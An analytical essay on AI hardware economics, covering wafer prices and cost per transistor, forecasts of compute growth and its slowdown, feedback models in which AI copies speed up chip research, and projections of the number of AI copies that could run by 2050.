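Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives a price of $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, which fits 15% more transistors in the same area. A 3-nanometre wafer costs about $20,000, so each transistor would cost 1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30 times as much. But TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report that 2-nanometre wafers cost only 10% to 20% more than 3-nanometre ones. In that case, the cost per transistor would change by at most about 4% in either direction.

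Design & Reuse calls 2 nanometres the first major node at which the cost per transistor rises, but this claim depends on the disputed 50% increase. Wafer prices may jump again at the next node, according to a rumour from the Taiwanese press reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*.

Accounts of the long-term trend also differ. TechSpot mentions a view that the cost per transistor has in some respects stagnated since the 28-nanometre node. Estimates compiled by the website Live in the Future show it falling about 18% a year from 2004 to 2011 and 9% a year from 2011 to 2022. These estimates rely on press reports and on published densities that real chips may not reach. For example, the H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, while the website lists 171 million for the chip's 5-nanometre generation. Transistors are probably getting cheaper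 much more slowly than they used to, and may have stopped getting cheaper.

Rising wafer costs have so far had little effect on the price of AI chips. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. Even if half of them were defective, an extra $10,000 per wafer would add about $330 to each good chip, or roughly 1% of its price. Wafer costs will matter more if competition forces chipmakers to sell closer to cost.

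### The forecast of a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that the computing power of the largest system a company uses to train one model will soon grow more slowly, because spending cannot keep rising at its recent pace. GPT-4's system had about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022. The system planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 has 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and is about 160 times as fast. This means computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, with cheaper computing contributing a factor of about 1.4 and bigger budgets contributing the rest.

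If the trend continued, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure barely plausible and the second out of reach unless AI becomes far more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, systems would grow only as computing gets cheaper, by 1.4-fold a year. Systems would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

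One respondent preferred to count chips instead of dollars, because prices include profit margins that might shrink if spending stalled. Growth then comes from more computing per square millimetre of chip, more chip area produced, and a larger share of production going to one system. For the next three years, the respondent multiplied 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 to get about 3.4-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure. For the period after the slowdown, the respondent's medians were 1.3 from production and 1.2 from hardware, or 1.56-fold growth a year. The 1.2 measures computing per unit of chip area, not per dollar.

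Nesov then allowed for some growth in budgets, so that the largest training system would cost about $840 billion in 2050, six times the $140 billion of 2028. This brought the second 2,000-fold increase forward to 2045. Spending would grow 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, for a combined 1.54-fold. The two sides' estimates were therefore close, at about 1.55-fold a year. At that rate, computing would grow about 1,700-fold from 2028 to 2045, compared with 300-fold at Nesov's original rate. They still differed about the path, since Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery from a lower level.

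Another participant thought the slowdown could be worse. Denser transistors have required ever larger research budgets, and sales of AI chips now fund a growing part of that research. If those sales stop growing, the research budgets may stop growing too, and computing per dollar would improve more slowly. Nesov replied that the trend had outlasted many specific explanations for it, and that the research funded by the current boom had not yet produced results.

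Nesov's forecast assumes that AI has no transformative commercial success, an outcome Nesov does not particularly expect but cannot rule out. It also concerns one company's training system, whereas growth in the world's installed stock of hardware would slow more gradually after spending levelled off.

Early evidence on Nesov's trend is mixed. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in late 2026, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, more than the 1.1 million Nesov expected at Abilene. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about a quarter of the 15 million that Nesov's trend implies for that year. Companies can train one model across several sites, so this does not prove that their systems are falling behind the trend.

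Construction time is another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that the Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI has since found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years.

### A one-off saving from chipmakers' margins

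Competition could make computing cheaper without any technical progress. If it removed profit equal to a share m of a system's price, a fixed budget would buy 1 / (1 − m) times as much computing. If m were 60%, the budget would buy 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much.

Nesov treats 60% as a maximum. An H100 in a large data centre costs about $49,000, including networking, buildings and power equipment, and $33,800 of that is the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were profit, that would be about $30,000, or 62% of the total. A later reply in the same discussion puts Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a data centre's cost.

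| Share of the price that competition could remove | Computing per dollar | Equivalent years of progress at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 0.9 |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.7 |
| 75% | 4 times | 4.1 |

The last row matches the fourfold gain that another participant expected from Nvidia's margins. Those margins could hardly yield that much for a whole data centre, because Nvidia's chips are only part of its cost. The 25% figure looks more realistic for a complete system.

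Companies can make this saving only once, so a forecaster who extrapolates from a price war will overestimate later growth. A 2.5-fold gain spread over 22 years adds about 4% a year. Google already gets its own chips at close to cost, so it has much less to gain. While factories are running at full capacity, lower margins save buyers money but do not increase the number of chips or copies.

### Reasons the gains could continue

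Chips designed only for inference could help most with memory bandwidth, where ordinary GPUs have improved least. Chips from Groq and Cerebras keep data in memory built into the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* reports that Groq's chip can move 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times as much as a B200. Built-in memory takes up a lot of chip area, so a large model has to be spread over many such chips, which makes them better suited to running copies quickly than cheaply.

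Stacking memory and logic would shorten the wires between them. By Ho and colleagues' figures, sending a bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, while sending it across the chip takes 0.6. If stacking cut the off-chip figure to 0.6 picojoules, moving data would take 40% to 94% less energy.

Optical links, which send data as light, are already on sale. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reports that Nvidia's first network switch with built-in optics is in full production. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* puts its power efficiency at five times that of earlier models. This saves power only in the network, so if switches used 10% of a data centre's power, making them five times as efficient would cut the total by 8%.

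Larger gains would require a different way of computing. Digital chips use thousands of switches to multiply two numbers, whereas an analog circuit can do it with a few movements of electric charge. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that such circuits could cut the energy per operation to between 0.001 and 0.1 picojoules. Nobody has shown that analog circuits can run a large model at a competitive speed, and they would need transistors optimised for different properties. Reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy they use, could in principle get below Ho and colleagues' limit, but they are very hard to build.

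Mamaluy and colleagues also cite a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims for a 100-fold improvement in energy efficiency within ten years and 1,000-fold within 20. The 20-year target requires an improvement of 41% a year, about the same as the recent trend for AI chips. It exceeds the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues expect from CMOS, so even continuing the present trend for 20 years would probably require a new kind of hardware.

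Chipmakers have avoided a predicted limit before, which gives some reason for optimism. In the early 2000s, the chip industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage, the current that escapes through idle transistors, would soon account for most of a processor's power use. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 built with older transistors would lose about 520 watts to leakage. Chipmakers instead adopted transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, which reduce the calculated loss to about a hundredth of a watt.

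But Dennard scaling did end, around the same time, and general-purpose processors got cheaper far more slowly afterwards. AI chips seem more likely to follow a similar path than to stop getting cheaper suddenly. Growth in computing per dollar could stay at about 37% a year into the early 2030s and then slow to perhaps 20% to 30%, though no source measures the later rate. Over 15 years, computing per dollar would increase 15-fold at 20% a year and 112-fold at 37%.

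## When AI copies help to design and build hardware

Forecasts that extend past improvements in chips assume that people will keep doing most of the research. If AI copies can do it instead, cheaper hardware will allow more copies to run, their research will make hardware cheaper still, and the rate of improvement may rise. Whether it rises depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much of the research AI can do.

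### Solomonoff's 1985 model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote this feedback down as two equations. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million at the time, and he assumed that the price would keep halving every four years. Ten thousand such machines, which he thought would roughly match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million in 2025. From that point on, the machines join the research:

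dm/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × m

Here m is the size of the research community, with its human members together counted as 1, and x is the computing power a dollar buys, relative to what it bought at the start. R is yearly spending on machines, as a share of what a whole artificial community costs at the start. The constant k is ln(2)/4, or about 0.173, so the human researchers alone would halve the price of computing power every four years, and a community twice as large would halve it every two.

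Solomonoff assumed spending of $10 million a year, which makes R equal to 0.1. Solving the equations for that case gives:

| Years after the start | Size of the research community |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 |
| 9.8 | 10 |
| 10.9 | 100 |
| 11.0 | Infinite |

The first doubling takes nearly half the time needed for the community to become infinite, and almost all of the growth comes in the last year or so. Changing the budget changes the total time by a much smaller factor. With ten times the budget, the community becomes infinite in under five years, and with a tenth of the budget, it takes about 21 years.

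Solomonoff wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped holding, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold instead. He considered continued exponential price declines the critical assumption, because they had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

The model also leaves out diminishing returns, so a community of a given size improves chips by the same percentage every year, however good the chips already are. It assumes no delay between having an idea for a better chip and running AI researchers on that chip.

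### Software, chip design and chip factories

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the feedback into three loops. AI can write better software, so that existing chips do more. It can improve chip technology, which covers the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It can also build more chips and factories with the help of robots.

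The table gives their rough estimate of the chance that each loop alone would keep progress speeding up once AI does all the work. The delays are based on the record of recent chips, factories and training runs.

| Loop | Delay before more copies can run | Chance of lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Almost none for more efficient code; three months or more if a model needs a new training run | About 50% |
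| Chip technology | About six months from tape-out to working chips, and about two years to large output for OpenAI's Jalapeño | About 65% |
| Chip production | About two years for a significant upgrade to a factory | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues are more confident about chip production because robots can build more robots. Twice as many robots build twice as many new ones, so their number grows at a steady rate even if robot technology never improves, and any improvement makes that growth accelerate. In a survey of economic research on transformative AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth across the whole economy, while automating research alone might not.

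But the software loop is much faster, so Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually waits for years of manufacturing and construction. In their example, AI does all AI research, no other bottleneck appears, and software progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks, less time than a factory needs to process a single wafer.

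If software did speed up this much, existing chips could run far more copies before better ones arrived. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current hardware could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if systems with that ability cost about as much to run as today's. Some of those copies could then work on chips, so the hardware loop may start with a large jump in research effort that doesn't depend on cheaper hardware.

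### The growth equation and its threshold

To add diminishing returns to Solomonoff's model, let A be price-performance and L the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A = k × L^a × A^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra research speeds up progress. It is below 1 if additional researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as chips get better. Solomonoff's model is the case where a is 1 and b is 0.

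Now suppose AI copies do all the research and their owners spend a constant amount on running them. Each time A doubles, the same money runs twice as many copies, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives:

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

If a is larger than b, growth speeds up as chips improve, and if a is smaller, it slows down even though the number of researchers keeps rising. The next table starts from the long-run rate of 37% a year and shows how many years each doubling of computing per dollar takes.

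| Doubling | a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 0.5, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Third | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The doublings in the first column come too fast for real chips. The first two take less than three and a half years in total, and Jalapeño takes nearly three years to go from the start of design to large-scale output. Copies cannot use the gains from a chip that nobody has made yet, so doubling times can keep shrinking only if companies also shorten the delay between design and production.

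Even a one-off increase in research effort takes years to show up in computing per dollar. If AI doubled the research effort at every chip company today, and a were 0.5, growth in computing per dollar would rise from 37% to about 56% a year. After ten years, computing per dollar would be 86 times today's level instead of 23 times. If the faster progress took three years to reach buyers, it would be 58 times. The 86 and 58 are both somewhat too high, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner.

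### What the history of Moore's law implies

Past growth rates can't reveal a and b separately, but they can reveal the ratio. When A grows at a steady rate, the push from extra research must exactly offset the growing difficulty:

a × growth of L = b × growth of A

so

a / b = growth of A / growth of L

Davidson and colleagues use r for the number of times that technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for AI software.

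The best-known data on chips come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. The paper measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort grew by about 6.7% a year and transistor density by 35% (both are logarithmic rates), so density grew about 5 times as fast as effort (35 / 6.7).

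The feedback argument only requires technology to grow faster than the research effort behind it. Although research became far less productive as effort rose 18-fold, transistor density still grew five times as fast as effort.

The weak point is that transistor density is not price-performance. Other measures from the same industry give very different ratios:

| Measure of progress | Its growth per year | Growth of research effort per year | Ratio |
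|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| AI chips, computing per dollar | 31% | 6.7% | 4.7 |
| AI chips, computing per dollar | 31% | 22% | 1.4 |
| CPUs, computing per dollar, 2015–2022 | 3.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 |

Only the first row uses matching data. The second and fourth take the effort figure from Bloom and co-authors, whose series ends in 2014. The third uses Wong and colleagues' figures, which imply that the work of designing a leading chip grew by 25% a year, or 22% as a logarithmic rate. That rate covers only design, and total research effort may have grown more slowly. Still, the table shows that an optimistic forecast depends on the choice of measure, since in the last row progress would have slowed even with AI doing all the research.

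The ratio overstates a/b when progress is slowing, because the growing difficulty then outweighs the extra research. This applies to CPUs after 2015, and it would apply to AI chips if their improvement slowed in the 2030s.

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start with an r of about 5. They lower it to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, with equipment and other costs making up the rest. They then double it to 6, because a developer with twice the computing power can also train a more capable model. They reduce it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and then by a further, unstated amount because experts expect physical limits. They conclude that r is "comfortably above 1", but the adjustments are guesses, and if r started at 1.4 instead of 5, the same adjustments would leave it close to 1.

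### Why the ratio can fall

The data from 1971 to 2014 cover more than 20 doublings of transistor density. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips can become at most 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100, which is fewer than eight doublings. As chips approach this limit, each further gain takes much more research, until no amount of research helps. A ratio measured when the limit was far away is therefore a poor guide to the last few doublings.

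Faster research would let hardware reach its limit sooner, but it wouldn't raise that limit. If computing per dollar could also grow at most 207-fold, steady growth of 37% a year would reach the limit in about 17 years, while the accelerating growth in the first column of the table of doublings would take seven. Forecasts for 2050 alone might then differ little between the two cases.

Davidson and colleagues accept that acceleration is always part of an S-shaped curve. Their example is the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Its growth has since slowed, mostly because people chose to have smaller families. No estimate of r based on earlier centuries would have revealed that cause.

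Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of what a buyer pays for. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The server accounts for about 69% of the cost of an H100 in a large data centre, so if AI made servers free and changed nothing else, the same money would buy only about 3.2 times as much computing. Faster chips avoid this particular limit because each building and power connection then supports more computing.

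### Experiments, factories and the work that remains

Suppose developing an improved chip takes 100 weeks of successive steps. AI can speed up 80 weeks of this work, including the design and much of the testing. The other 20 weeks consist of fabrication, laboratory measurements and decisions that people choose to make themselves.

| AI's speed on the 80 weeks | Total time | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
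| 10 times faster | 28 weeks | 3.6 times |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 weeks | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 20 weeks | 5 times |

Amdahl's law also applies here, so making AI faster adds very little once it works ten times as fast as people. Having AI do more of the work helps far more, because the limit on the overall speedup rises to tenfold if AI can do 90% of the work and a hundredfold if it can do 99%. In the economic model of Jones (2025), the share of research tasks that AI performs matters, as do its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

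The remaining steps in chipmaking are unusually hard to shorten because developing new process nodes requires physical experiments. More AI copies could plan more varied tests and learn more from each batch of test wafers. They could also replace some experiments with simulation, but a new material may behave in ways that existing data don't cover.

Building more chips also takes more machines. A chip factory needs hundreds of specialised tools, and ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. ASML depends on suppliers of lasers and precision mirrors, who need trained staff and tools of their own. If AI doubled the output of every factory in this chain except one, that factory would still limit the output of finished chips. This is why Davidson and colleagues, when they give the production loop high odds, assume robots that can do all the physical work, though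 no such robots exist yet.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that bottlenecks need not stop the acceleration if AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough. In their simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, yet growth becomes explosive within six years. Gains in one field help the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. The result shows that automating a little hardware research can matter when software research is fully automated. The outcome depends on how quickly AI can take over the last difficult tasks, and Chan and colleagues say that no data exist on which tasks those will be.

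### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of runaway machine intelligence rest on growth assumptions with too little support. He wants strong evidence for lasting acceleration because it is rare. He sees reasons to expect the opposite, since good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical limits eventually end every hardware trend. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability.

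The growing difficulty of research does not settle the question, because the ratio a/b already includes it. Each doubling of transistor density took more researchers than the one before, and the ratio was still near 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly finds that software progress has probably outpaced the growth in research effort.

His point about modest gains in ability matters less for the number of copies than for machine intelligence. Doubling the available computing doubles the number of copies that can run, even if it makes the AI system no smarter. More copies are enough for the feedback to work, as long as the system can already do useful chip research and the work divides well among many copies.

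The demand for evidence is harder to answer. All the data behind these ratios come from periods when people did the research, using their own judgement, physical labour and laboratories. AI copies may be better or worse than people at turning effort into progress. Thorstad's remaining two points, bottlenecks and physical limits, seem the strongest objections to the hardware loop in particular, since software can improve without new factories.

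### Feedback through money

Copies can also increase the amount of hardware without doing any chip research, by earning the money to buy it. In Epoch AI's GATE model, more computing lets AI take over more tasks in the economy. Output rises, and investors put part of it into more computing and further research. The model includes diminishing returns to research and adjustment costs that make sudden increases in investment expensive.

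These costs represent much of what slows real construction, but modelling delays as costs assumes that spending more can partly overcome them. A company can pay overtime to finish a data centre early, but it can't get a wafer through the factory in a week, however much it pays. GATE's results for the next few decades depend mainly on how fast AI automates tasks and how much investors are willing to spend in advance.

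Cunningham and colleagues note that the same loop already operates inside individual companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. This can speed up one company's progress without visibly affecting the wider economy. The growth in worldwide hardware spending since 2023 already includes spending from this loop, so a forecaster who extends recent spending trends and then adds a separate boost for AI revenue counts the same money twice.

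### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct test so far, in September 2026. They asked whether AI software research could already keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. To measure ability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Developers have been making training algorithms about three times as efficient each year, which is worth about seven points on the index.
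2. Research effort has also been growing about threefold a year, so past progress of this size has taken a tripling of effort.
3. To replace that outside growth, a seven-point gain in ability must itself triple research effort, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time studies could not show that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If all of that came from the 16 points, each point added

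ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9%. At that rate the feedback has a little over half the strength it needs, so any burst of progress that it sets off will fade.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is based on the engineers' own impressions, and research depends on computing for experiments as well as human labour. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point. The engineers also used Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one behind the 16 points.

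Other uncertainties could reverse the result. A more recent estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would pass it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort as a whole now grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23%.

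Averaging over the whole period may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 17%, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their calculation is reasonable evidence that this acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

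### The same test for hardware

Cunningham and colleagues hold the supply of chips fixed and leave hardware research to future work. But one of their rules can be used to work out what the hardware loop would need. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, research effort responds to each input in proportion to that input's share of the budget. When AI copies account for 10% of spending, 1% more copies increase research effort by about 0.1%.

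A doubling of computing per dollar doubles the number of copies that a fixed budget can run. It therefore raises research effort in proportion to the copies' share of spending, and the condition for acceleration becomes:

(a / b) × share of research spending that goes on AI copies > 1

The share has to exceed 20% if the ratio is 5, and 71% if it is 1.4. If labour makes up only 60% of hardware research, as Davidson and colleagues assume, AI could replace every researcher and the product of the lower ratio and the share would still be 0.84, below the 1 needed for acceleration. Their doubling to account for more capable models would raise the product to about 1.7. At the lower ratio, acceleration therefore depends on whether developers keep using extra computing to make AI researchers better as well as more numerous.

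Chip companies also pay for computing to run simulations, which gets cheaper along with everything else and adds to the share. That part of the loop has operated for decades, so the historical growth rates already include its effect.

The share spent on AI copies is probably far below 20% today, because people still do most chip research, and much of the other spending goes on test equipment and wafers. It could rise quickly, as OpenAI's coding figures show for software. Even then, the first chips to benefit would need two or three years to reach data centres in large numbers, and several more to make up most of the installed stock. The long-run trend of 37% a year therefore needs little adjustment for this feedback in forecasts up to about 2030. For later years, forecasters can track how much chip companies spend on AI copies compared with engineers' pay.

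## Projecting the number of copies to 2050

Forecasting the number of copies requires a starting count as well as growth rates. The count can start from today's hardware or from the day a developer finishes training a new system.

### The count on the day training ends

Training a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a system has enough hardware to run many copies. Training a language model takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If training lasts T seconds, the hardware delivers 6PD / T FLOP/s. A copy needs 2P FLOP for each token, so at r tokens a second it needs 2P × r FLOP/s. Dividing the first speed by the second gives the number of copies:

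N = 3 × D / (T × r)

The number of parameters cancels out because a larger model needs proportionally more hardware both to train and to run each copy. With 15 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training and ten tokens a second per copy, N is about 520,000.

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who described the three feedback loops, used this method for GPT-4 and got 300,000 copies. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which is 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that is enough for 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Some versions of the calculation use a training total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is closer to Epoch AI's later estimate but would give only 200,000 copies.

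The method's most important assumption is that the chips achieve the same utilisation when running copies as in training. They usually achieve less. Dean assumes 40% for training, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference. Those figures reduce the 520,000 copies to between 65,000 and 390,000. Long texts would lower the count further, because each copy would need more memory. The method also assumes that the developer keeps the hardware. If it rented the chips and spent its whole budget on training, it would need more money to run any copies.

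Other omissions make the count too low. The 6PD rule covers only pre-training, the initial training on text. Developers then train the model further on tasks, and Dean expects this later stage to take 95% of training compute by late 2027. If all the training still fits into 100 days, the hardware must be 20 times as large as pre-training alone would need, and could run about 10 million copies instead of 520,000. Developers also have hardware they do not use for training. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its computing for training in 2024, so switching everything to inference would multiply the count by 2.5. If the copies could do most remote jobs, their owner could also outbid other customers for rented chips.

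The count for a future system depends on how much computing each token will need. Suppose a later training run uses 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's over the same number of days:

| Growth in computing per token | Copies at ten tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 300,000 |
| 100-fold | 30 million |
| None | 3 billion |

Davidson assumed the middle row for GPT-6, with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the training data of GPT-4. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed something closer to the last row, because efficiency gains had kept prices for the leading models roughly flat as they improved. The choice between these assumptions changes the result 10,000-fold, far more than any correction for utilisation.

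### Whether a later arrival means more copies at once

The starting count also depends on whether hardware or software delayed the system. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines versions of an argument by Moravec, Solomonoff and others that cheap hardware will exceed the brain's computing power within a few decades and that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades after that. On this argument, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

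Critics usually reply that good hardware doesn't guarantee good software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of the talk he gave with Shulman, considers what happens if the critics are right. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its developers can afford, so they can run few extra copies until they get more chips. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, they can run many copies immediately, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg calls the spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and concludes that people who expect AI to arrive late should also expect it to arrive abruptly.

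If the number of copies that a fixed budget can run grows by 37% a year, a ten-year delay would multiply it by 23 and a 20-year delay by about 540. But the argument depends on several assumptions that look weaker now than in 2010.

Sandberg's projection underestimates the number of copies after an early arrival. The hardware that trained a system that learns from data can run hundreds of thousands of copies of that system, even if the developer used every chip it could afford. An early arrival may therefore be more abrupt than Sandberg expected.

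The argument also assumes that a system that arrives later needs no more computing per copy. This would be true if the missing idea worked on a small model. But if developers use each improvement in hardware to train larger models, as they have recently done, the computing needed per copy rises during the delay. If parameters and training data grow in equal proportion, 100 times as much training compute allows only ten times as many copies.

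The projection also assumes that hardware will keep improving while AI disappoints. That was a natural assumption when sales of personal computers and phones funded most chip research. But AI chip sales now fund a growing share of that research, and a long disappointment would reduce those sales.

The argument is also in tension with Sandberg's own explanation for slow progress in AI, which is that research has bottlenecks additional people can't remove, such as rare insights and experiments that must be done in sequence. In his example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. If that is true of human researchers, a million extra copies may not speed up research much either, although faster copies would help with the steps that depend on thinking.

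The conclusion that many copies could be run is better supported than the conclusion that they would appear suddenly. Cheaper hardware allows more copies of any given system. But if AI improves in many small steps, weaker systems will already be using most of the hardware when the human-level one arrives, and the change will be spread over years. A sudden jump requires one late discovery that greatly raises ability without raising the computing needed per copy.

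### A projection in which only chips improve

The projection starts from a round figure of 100 million copies worldwide in 2026, each about as capable as GPT-5 and writing 35 tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 12.5 such copies for each H100 equivalent used for inference. Chip designers had sold 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and installation takes several months, so about 18 million were probably working by spring 2026. If 44% of those run copies, the same share as at OpenAI, there are about 99 million copies.

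This starting count could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would throw off the projection for every later year by the same factor. An error in a growth rate would compound over time.

The next table holds yearly spending and compute per copy fixed, so only computing per dollar grows.

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2040 | Growth by 2050 | Copies in 2050 |
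|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 times | 13 times | 80 times | 8 billion |
| 37% | 3.5 times | 82 times | 1,900 times | 190 billion |
| 49% | 4.9 times | 270 times | 14,000 times | 1.4 trillion |

The choice of rate makes little difference for 2030, when all three results are within a factor of 2.4 of one another. By 2050, the highest is 180 times the lowest. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives similar uncertainty. With 15 yearly changes on record and the volatility of transistor prices, the 95% range around the figure of 1,900 extends about 40-fold in each direction.

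These growth factors apply only to each year's purchases. By the stock equation, the installed stock would grow somewhat more, because it is still small compared with current sales. If spending levelled off in 2026, hardware bought over several years of similar budgets would accumulate in data centres and raise the number of copies by a further, one-time factor of 1.5 to 2.

The middle row's figure for 2050 is probably too high. If the yearly gain drops to 20–30% from 2032 onward, as physical and economic limits suggest, the number of copies grows 180-fold to 740-fold by 2050.

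Steady progress in chips with flat spending would also be unusual. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the singularity hypothesis, Thorstad criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for assuming that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, when the effort had in fact grown.

### Changing one factor at a time

To compare the factors, the next table changes one of them in each row and keeps the others as in the 37% case.

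| What changes | Growth in copies by 2030 | Growth in copies by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 times | 1,900 times |
| Computing per dollar grows 20% a year after 2032 | 3.5 times | 180 times |
| Spending halves by 2030 and stays there | 1.8 times | 960 times |
| Spending grows 3% a year, about as fast as the economy | 4.0 times | 3,900 times |
| Spending grows 50% a year to 2030, then 3% | 18 times | 17,000 times |
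| Software efficiency triples each year to 2030, then stops | 290 times | 150,000 times |
| AI raises chip progress to 56% a year from 2029 | 4.0 times | 29,000 times |

Software contributes the most to growth in the number of copies by 2030. Threefold gains each year for four years multiply the number by 81, while chips multiply it by 3.5 and spending by at most about 5. This comparison applies only to copies with today's ability.

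Spending is the next most important factor in the short run. Growth of 50% a year would raise AI investment from about 1% of world output in 2026 to about 5% of today's output in 2030. This assumption is extreme but arithmetically possible. After that, spending can't grow much faster than the economy. In the table, its effect on the 2050 count ranges from a halving to a ninefold increase.

The rate of chip progress affects the number of copies in 2050 more than spending does. Progress of 49% a year gives 180 times as many copies as progress of 20% a year, and even a slowdown that begins in 2032 reduces the number about tenfold.

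The last row comes from the feedback model, in which AI doubles the research effort at chip companies in 2026 and the faster progress reaches buyers three years later. The effect is too small to notice by 2030, but by 2050 it multiplies the number of copies by 15. This is an upper estimate for a doubling of effort, since the model's growth rate stays at 56% throughout. Acceleration could still exceed forecasts if AI raises research effort much more than twofold.

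### How long software gains can last

The table stops software gains in 2030 because extending them to 2050 gives impossible results. A threefold gain each year for 24 years would multiply efficiency by about 280 billion. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion parameters for each token, so if every gain came from a smaller model, the system of 2050 would match GPT-5 with about one parameter.

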